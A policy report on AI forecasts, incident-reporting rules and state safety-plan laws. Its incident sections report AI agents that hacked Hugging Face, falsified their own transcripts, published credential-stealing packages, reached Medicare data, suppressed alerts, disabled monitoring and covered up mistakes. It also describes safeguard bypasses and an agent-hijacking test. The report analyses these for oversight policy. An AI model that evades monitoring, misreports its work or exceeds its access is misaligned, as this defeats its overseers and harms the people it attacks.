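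A survey can mislead people even when its forecasts are sound. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later judge AI progress to have been "rapid". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), it reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report after this criticism.

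### titotal's criticism of *AI 2027*

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* came from a physicist who blogs as titotal. He examined the project's model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task the best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extended METR's trend, and in about 45% of its simulations each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

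If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for an endless series of doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. When one reader changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around mid-2026, though the median was 2035. titotal found little justification for this curve, and showed that another curve fitted METR's data equally well but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030. He also found that a chart the team had publicised didn't come from its model.

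Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of these points in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, and paid titotal and another critic $500 each. Correcting all the faults moved the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The direct corrections from titotal accounted for nine months of the change.

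But they kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never produce. They also think a two-year task needs few skills that a one-year task doesn't. titotal doubts this, partly because AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Current data can't settle the question because nobody has tested AI on many tasks that take people months.

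They also defend publishing an uncertain model, since people who ignore models still have to guess. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to guess how long lawyers will be in demand. *The practical value of flawed models* similarly praises titotal's technical work but finds him too confident about its philosophical implications.

A flawed model can be better than none, but much depends on how its authors present it. The corrected 30% would still justify preparations that are worth making at a probability of 20% or more. A reader who remembered only "2027" would have been more badly misled, and may trust the next warning less if the predicted events don't happen that year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the forecasts slightly earlier again after Kokotajlo's April revision.

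### Which outputs are safest to publish

Records of past progress, such as spending, computing power and test scores, are probably the safest to publish. Developers already know their own figures, so officials and the public gain more from seeing them than developers do. Forecasts with exact definitions, stated probabilities and a date for checking them are nearly as safe, because readers can learn which forecasters to trust. Forecasts of what would follow from a particular test result are even more useful to officials who have to plan.

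The value of research on how to overcome a shortage of chips or electricity depends much more on who reads it. It can help a regulator judge whether export controls will work, but it can also help a company avoid them. A forecaster could give the sensitive part to officials privately, but independent researchers couldn't then check it. New benchmarks raise a similar problem and are safer if developers can't see the questions.

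The effects of scenarios are the hardest to predict. An official who has never thought about powerful AI may read one and start preparing, but an official who already wants to beat China may read it and try to move faster. Describing slow futures alongside fast ones, and giving the probability of each, can lower that risk.

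## Reporting AI incidents to authorities

Incident reports give authorities information about what AI systems have already done, whereas evaluations and forecasts estimate what systems might do. The developer usually learns of an incident first and may prefer not to disclose it. As of September 2026, no federal law required American AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California requires such reports, New York will from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

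### Choices in a reporting rule

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Some systems are meant to help an industry learn from mistakes, and others to hold companies responsible. Few do both, because people who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer what they did wrong. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

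Lawmakers have to decide whether to require reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. One example is an agent that escapes its test environment and then does nothing. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of these incidents.

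Developers know most about their own tests, but users and outside companies see other problems. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. A public hotline would therefore miss many problems unless AI companies also had to pass on complaints. Employees may need legal protection before they report their own company. California's expert panel wants to extend that protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

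A regulator can act on a report, but it gives companies more reason to fear reporting, and it may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. An agency without the power to punish may receive more reports, but it has to persuade somebody else to act on them.

A short reporting deadline helps officials contain the damage, but the company may not know the cause by then. The usual solution is to require a brief notice first and a full account later. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU AI Act explicitly allows an incomplete first report for high-risk AI systems.

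### No-blame reporting and reporting to an enforcer

The best-known no-blame system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received over two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say some contained safety information that no other source had. The number of reports is good evidence that people will report under these conditions, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented.

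American railways copied the system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A promise of confidentiality evidently isn't enough to make companies take part. AI companies may behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

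The evidence for reporting to an enforcer comes from data breaches. Kesari (2023) found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. This is better evidence of reduced harm than a count of aviation reports. But stolen customer data is a familiar problem with an obvious victim, and a law written for it may work less well for strange behaviour by an AI agent.

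The two approaches can coexist if companies must report serious harm and anyone can report near misses confidentially. A 2025 expert report for California recommended a similar system, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

### The definitions and deadlines in force

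California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" identically, as does Illinois's SB 315. The definition has four parts:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
3. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
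4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under this definition, a foreign government could steal a frontier model's weights and the developer might have nothing to report until somebody got hurt.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report them to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. For both duties, the Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property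 or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized these terms as vague. The table's deadlines for high-risk systems come from a practical guide, *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours |
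| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases |

California may soon change its rules, though none of the proposed changes is law yet. In September Governor Newsom asked for ways to make companies report loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals, which include wider incident reporting. The panel also wants a 48-hour deadline.

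### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that American law may not have required the company to tell anyone. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply.

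That clause has three conditions. First, the agents had to deceive OpenAI. Whether they did was unclear when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, but it seems more likely now because investigators found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. Second, the deception had to occur outside a test designed to produce it, which it probably did, since the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. Third, the event had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition, because a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of mass injury.

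Their reading seems right, at least in that a company's lawyers could honestly have concluded that no report was due. They also point out that the law puts the steps in the wrong order. A report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but a company often can't tell whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe until somebody has investigated it. Even a required report needs little more than the date and a short description.

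OpenAI did report the attack to the European AI Office, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act may not have clearly required this. Only "serious harm to property" could plausibly apply, and lawyers usually take property there to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, but the Commission enforces the rules for these models, so its interpretation matters.

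The Act also may not apply to a model that nobody has put on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on July 9, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the research model too. If the research model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

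OpenAI's practice shows how much discretion this leaves. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

LawAI wants California to list events that a company can observe directly, such as theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. The company would report these even if they caused no harm. It would also report incidents involving any of its models, because SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the research model may have used fewer.

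### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents reached non-public data in an Australian government health portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on September 10.

Even if OpenAI discovered the breach on the last day of August, it waited ten days to disclose it. A 48-hour deadline would have forced disclosure at least eight days sooner. California's 15-day deadline would have made a difference only if OpenAI discovered the breach before August 26. Neither deadline would have shortened the delay between June and August, because both run from discovery. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require companies to look for such incidents.

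The American definition probably wouldn't have covered the breach, since there is no sign that it injured anybody. If the definition had covered it, OpenAI would have reported to California's emergency office, which may share reports with other American officials but has no duty to warn a foreign victim. LawAI says OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it told the European AI Office. A separate duty to notify the victim would have been more useful to Australia than any of these reports.

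### The claim that reporting is no-regret

Supporters say that a report takes a company a few hours and can only improve what officials know. They expect officials to receive a few reassuring reports if AI systems turn out to be fairly safe, and to learn of the danger before a disaster if they are not.

Authorities clearly have something to learn from incident reports. According to KPBS, California says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control, more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that this is the company's own count, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

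However, a reporting rule is no-regret only if companies discover at least as many problems as they would without it and officials don't make worse decisions because of the reports, and either condition could fail.

### Whether companies would look less

A company has to report only the incidents it knows about, so it can avoid reporting by monitoring its models less. LawAI identifies a version of this problem in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessments, so a company that investigates less has less to report.

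Suppose that finding an incident saves a company $1 million in later damage, but reporting it costs $1.5 million in legal trouble and bad publicity. A company that cares only about money will stop looking, because each discovery loses it $0.5 million. Now suppose that outsiders discover 20% of the incidents it misses, and that the company then pays the same $1.5 million plus a fine of F million for failing to monitor. It will start looking again if

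0.2 × (1.5 + F) > 0.5,

which means a fine above $1 million. If outsiders discover only 5% of the incidents, the fine has to exceed $8.5 million. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, since neither of the two victims Anthropic first contacted had noticed that its models had broken in.

California's lawsuit makes the incentive worse, because the attorney general used OpenAI's count of its own failures against it. A company that hadn't kept count would have had no such figure to admit. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would together pay only $400,000. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more.

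Keeping quiet is also risky. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators and discouraging employees from speaking up.

Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive not to look for incidents by requiring reasonable monitoring, as LawAI proposes, and by protecting companies that report. The European Commission already accepts that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. LawAI suggests that Europe could go further and shield whoever reports an incident from sanctions, as aviation rules do. Full immunity would let a reckless company escape punishment by reporting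 what it did. A narrower protection would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them punish any wrongdoing they could prove without it.

Even a company that looks hard for incidents can miss some. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

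It isn't yet clear whether the lawsuit has made companies more secretive. Two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI voluntarily published six reports of misbehaviour, including cases of agents covering up mistakes and presenting invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. If OpenAI and its competitors now stop publishing such reports, that would be some evidence for the objection.

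### Too many reports, leaks and hasty laws

A rule that covers near misses could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If an agency received 301 reports and investigated 30 at random, it would have about a 10% chance of picking the harmful one. But suppose its staff first read a short form for each report, recognised a harmful event 90% of the time, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. They would then investigate about 16 reports, with a 90% chance of including the harmful one. So an agency can handle a large number of reports if the first form is short and its staff know what to look for.

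Reports can also leak. A description of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, and a competitor could benefit from reading about a rival's failures. But California's current rules may allow too little sharing. Officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not to another developer with the same weakness. LawAI wants California to send such developers confidential alerts, which could describe the weakness without naming the company that found it.

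Another worry is that a dramatic report will lead to a bad law. The American ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a warning from Amazon, which was in effect an incident report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives a similar example from aviation. After the crash of Colgan flight 3407, the FAA raised the minimum flying experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours. Both pilots on that flight already had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule didn't address what had gone wrong.

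However, governments hear about dramatic incidents even without required reports. The Hugging Face attack prompted new proposals in California, though state law may not have required anyone to report it. Regular reports would at least let legislators see whether an alarming case was typical, but they would help less if officials released only the most frightening ones.

### Ortega's proposal for national security threats

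California's emergency office can receive a report but can't order the company to investigate or send more information. Collecting reports may still help if the companies themselves learn from them, as in aviation, but it won't stop a company that ignores the lesson. Ortega, of Apollo Research, proposes a system in which a government agency could also respond. It would work as follows:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, a company writes a "national security case", which is a safety case about threats to national security.
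2. The company reports any event that weakens a claim in that case, within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency response.
4. The agency can then investigate the cause, with access to the company's documents and some access to the model's internal workings.
5. It can order every relevant company, not only the one that reported, to fix the same weakness.

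In Ortega's example, a company claims that its safeguards stop criminals from using a model for cyberattacks. It then discovers that someone has got around them to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. Nobody has damaged the grid, but the claim was wrong, so the company reports the event six hours later. The agency warns the grid, finds the trick that defeated the safeguards, and makes other developers test their models against it.

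This definition covers near misses without requiring companies to report every small fault. It also gives companies less to argue about after an incident, because they have already written down what they expect not to happen. But Ortega admits that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event counts as an incident only if it weakens a claim they made. To counter this, the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

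The proposal applies only to publicly released models, so it would have covered the Hugging Face attack only through Sol, if at all. Ortega says companies could in principle write such cases for internal models too. After the events of 2026, that extension looks necessary.

Ortega defends the agency's powers by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report some events within an hour, even when nobody was close to harm, and the regulator can investigate and change the safety rules. The comparison supports the powers, but it also shows that an agency may use them slowly. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the regulator began a research programme on fire safety and issued its new rules in 1980.

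## Laws that make developers publish their safety plans

Unlike an incident report, a published safety plan could help before something goes wrong, because it commits the developer to precautions that outsiders can check. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring such plans, and the European Union asks for similar ones under a voluntary code.

### What the laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply in full to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a plan on ten subjects, including which abilities it treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it decides whether to release a model and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also publish a report on each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent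 to which outside evaluators took part.

California's SB 53 only requires a company to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law sets no standard for the plan. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires more detail. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit, which neither of the other states requires.

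| Law | What the plan must describe | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | How the company "approaches" the ten subjects | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "In detail", how it "handles" them | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, plans and audits from January 2028 | How it "approaches" them | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

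Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, along with anything that would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. They confidentially send state officials their assessments of risks from internal use. California's legislators had planned to make those assessments public but dropped the plan because of opposition, so the public won't see them even for an unreleased model like the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

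In all three states, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own plan or misleads the public about following it. Private citizens can't sue under the New York or Illinois law.

Winter and Bullock point out that the EU Code of Practice calls for much more information than the state laws do, but mostly for the benefit of officials. Because the Code isn't binding, a company that broke its plan wouldn't automatically break the law.

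### What the laws add to voluntary plans

The major developers were publishing safety plans before any law required it, so most of these plans should not be counted as an effect of the laws. The laws add plans from companies that would not have published one, and make it harder for the others to stop publishing theirs. They also let an attorney general punish false claims. New York's legislators found that some developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient.

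Outsiders can compare a precise plan with what the company does. OpenAI had defined its "Critical" level of hacking ability before it tested Astra, so anyone could ask whether its response matched its plan. If it had promised only to take appropriate care, nobody could have shown that it had broken the promise.

Published plans can also improve later laws, because legislators who have read several companies' plans will know which precautions are practical before they require them. From 2029, Illinois officials must send legislators a yearly report with any changes to the law they recommend. But SB 53 has applied for less than a year and the other two laws haven't taken effect, so there is little evidence yet that mandatory plans change what companies do.

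### What publication and audits cost

Winter and Bullock's estimate of about five companies each sending one email every few months is the most concrete evidence that disclosure takes little work. But that estimate is for a federal rule on confidential reports, and it leaves out the work of producing the information, most of which is testing that the companies already do. The state laws also let a company include the information in a longer document that it publishes anyway, such as the technical description it releases with a model.

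Audits cost more. Winter and Bullock call the burden "fairly minimal" if the rules are well designed, but give no figure. They also note that some leading companies have asked for audits. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. Illinois's requirement remained contentious among some industry groups, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary.

### Why a vague plan may be the safest

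A company that writes its own plan can avoid liability by promising very little. If it promises only to assess biological risks carefully and take appropriate measures, an attorney general would struggle to prove that it had broken its promise. An attorney general could prove a breach if the company had instead promised to delay any model that scores above 20% on a named test of bioweapons knowledge until two outside experts approve its safeguards.

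Suppose, using invented numbers, that the precise promise would earn the company customer trust worth $2 million, but there is a 20% chance that keeping it will later cost $20 million in lost sales. If the company breaks the promise, it has a 50% chance of being fined. A company that cares only about money will make the promise if it would cost less than $2 million on average, and will keep it only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it.

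| Fine | Cheaper choice if the promise becomes inconvenient | Average cost of making the promise | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Break it, at an average cost of $0.5 million | $0.1 million | Makes the promise and breaks it when necessary |
| $30 million | Break it, at an average cost of $15 million | $3 million | Writes a vague plan |
| $50 million | Keep it, at a cost of $20 million | $4 million | Writes a vague plan |

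In this example, no fine would get the company to both make the promise and keep it. The company would do both only if keeping the promise cost less than $10 million, because 20% of that is the $2 million the promise earns. A fine can make a company keep a promise it was willing to make at full cost, but it can't make the company promise more.

The actual laws are closest to the first row. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered. The fine therefore gives a company little reason to write a vague plan or to keep a precise one. Bad publicity and other lawsuits may matter more than the fine. California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's count of its own failures against it, and company lawyers will expect safety plans to be used the same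 way.

California's legislators originally proposed fines of up to $10 million but settled for $1 million. They also left companies more room to be vague. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final law requires them to describe their approach.

### Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause

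Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety plan, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition makes sense as a response to competition, since a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and may not delay dangerous AI by much. The main argument against the change is that companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. A promise to pause if named competitors did the same would address the worry about competition and be easier to check.

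The change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it resembles what the vagueness argument predicts. But the timing is weak evidence that the law caused it, and competition alone could explain it. A pause could cost Anthropic far more than $1 million, so fear of the fine seems an unlikely motive.

State law would allow a similar change even to a plan the law requires. A developer can weaken its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid the fine for breaking a promise by removing the promise from its plan first. Legislators could require public notice before a weaker version takes effect, while letting companies strengthen their plans immediately. But the delay would sometimes make a company keep a precaution that had stopped working.

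### Minimum content and outside audits

The most direct way to address vagueness is through a law that specifies what a plan must contain. It could require each company to name its tests, the results that would make it act, and what it would then do. New York's requirement to describe these things "in detail" is a step toward this, and the office that administers the RAISE Act can add publication requirements without a new law. But the office needs staff who can tell a serious threshold from a meaningless one. Detailed requirements could also tie companies to tests that no longer suit newer models, and some published details could help attackers.

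Illinois's audits are better at catching dishonesty than vagueness. The auditor sees the material the company withheld from the public, checks whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the plan would keep anyone safe, so a company could pass by following a vague plan perfectly. Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge both whether a plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Judging adequacy takes much more expertise, and evaluators and government institutions already compete for the same few experts.

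To keep auditors independent, the law also bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. The developer can also make the auditor work on site and restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but makes a thorough audit harder. A state could choose the auditors itself, though it would then need to know which ones were competent.

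### Whether compliance favours large companies

A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Such costs could help the largest developers by discouraging smaller competitors.

The revenue threshold is the main answer to this objection. California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations. A frontier model developer below the threshold has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, partly because it failed to address smaller developers, according to CIO Dive.

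Under the exemption, a company with little revenue but a lot of investors' money could train a very powerful model without publishing a safety plan. Legislators could close this gap at a modest cost to small companies by requiring a short plan from every frontier developer and audits only of the largest.

### When thresholds go out of date

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say this threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier research, so it understates what R1 cost to develop, but a law that counted only training costs would still not have covered R1.

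New York's RAISE Act originally set a similar threshold, at $100 million in computing costs, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The current threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated in the same way. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A company could then build an equally capable model without the law applying to it.

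Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general this power, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year. A regulator can act faster than a legislature, but voters have less control over it, and small companies can't be sure that the rules won't soon reach them. Winter and Bullock suspect that SB 1047's drafters added the cost threshold to reassure these companies. As a compromise, the law could let the regulator move the threshold within set limits.

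### Political will and federal preemption

Some people who want stricter rules worry that passing a weak law will leave legislators unwilling to do more. Illinois offers some evidence against this. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), less than a year after California had dropped its own audit requirement. The signing came the day before OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack, so alarm about the attack can't explain the decision. But one state's decision doesn't show that Congress would do the same.

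State laws might also provoke Congress to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. In June 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* mentions that states have also faced the prospect of Justice Department lawsuits and less federal money for broadband.

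The usual argument for preemption is that companies shouldn't have to follow a patchwork of state rules. In April, Winter and Bullock called this problem almost purely hypothetical. It is slightly less hypothetical now, since Skadden advises developers to work out how to combine compliance programmes for three states. The states have reduced the problem by copying one another, but New York weakened its law to do so. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The state also stopped requiring a company to have a plan before it releases a model.

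Illinois has a better way to avoid duplication. Its officials can recognise a federal standard with equivalent incident reporting and audits, and a company that meets that standard also satisfies the state law. Winter and Bullock similarly want Congress to override state rules only when it has decided what should replace them. They point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad ban on state rules would probably leave nothing in their place for years.

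### Whether early rules can be repealed

Winter and Bullock also warn that regulations are often harder to change than people expect. They use this to argue against strict early rules, but it also applies to publication rules. An agency may keep collecting plans that nobody reads, and firms that make money from audits will have a reason to defend the rules.

New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, so a state can change an AI law quickly when the industry wants it to. A rule that protects established companies from competitors may be harder to remove. The RAISE Act has no expiry date. If it lapsed after, say, five years, legislators would have to decide whether the published plans had been useful, but companies would also get another chance to weaken the law.

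## How the proposals help and hinder one another

The effect of one measure can depend on which others are already in place, though legislators and funders usually consider them one at a time. Suppose a country could set up an institute to evaluate AI models, give officials the power to demand reports from developers, or do both. The values below are invented, and doing neither counts as 0.

| | No reporting powers | Reporting powers |
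|---|---|---|
| No evaluation institute | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation institute | −1 | +5 |

Without reporting powers, the institute loses a point because developers drop some precautions when their models pass, and bad results never reach anyone who would act on them. Reporting powers achieve nothing without the institute because developers have found little to report. With both, officials learn of a dangerous model in time to act.

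Someone who judged each measure separately would reject the institute, see no reason for the reporting powers and miss a gain of 5 points. If p is the chance that legislators will grant the powers, the institute is worth

5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1,

which is positive when p is above about 17%. The country can avoid this gamble by introducing the reporting powers first, because it then never falls below 0.

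Supporters can make the opposite mistake by adding the two benefits together. The institute adds 5 points if the powers already exist, and the powers add 6 if the institute already exists, but the country gains 5 points in total from having both, not 11.

Other measures get in each other's way. The most serious conflict is between security and outside scrutiny.

### Security against outside access

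A developer protects its models partly by limiting who can see them and who can learn how they work, but evaluators, auditors, whistleblowers and journalists need some of the same information to check the company's claims.

How much outside access conflicts with security depends on how strict the security already is. If the risk of a leak rises in proportion to the number of people with access, six outside evaluators raise it by 1.2% at a company where 500 employees have access, but by 20% where only 30 do. So outside access weakens security only slightly at the lower end of RAND's scale and much more at the top.

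Evaluators who are given access to a company's internal information may still be unable to publish all they learn. Over about 11 weeks in 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff, so that METR could estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR concluded that they were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

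Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that revealing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell which explains a particular redaction.

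METR's access was still valuable. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

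Outside access can also make a product more secure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. The testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

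Rules that protect secrets can discourage employees from speaking to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear could do harm whichever account is right. Laws that protect employees who report dangers to the authorities don't necessarily protect those who talk to a private evaluator.

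### Secure rooms and staged access

The simplest compromise is a secure room, where evaluators study a model on the company's own devices and can't take a copy away. This protects the weights well, but an evaluator can still remember a training method. The company also controls what is in the room. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which staff from the non-profit Transluce will work on-site at OpenAI. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what access the evaluators lacked.

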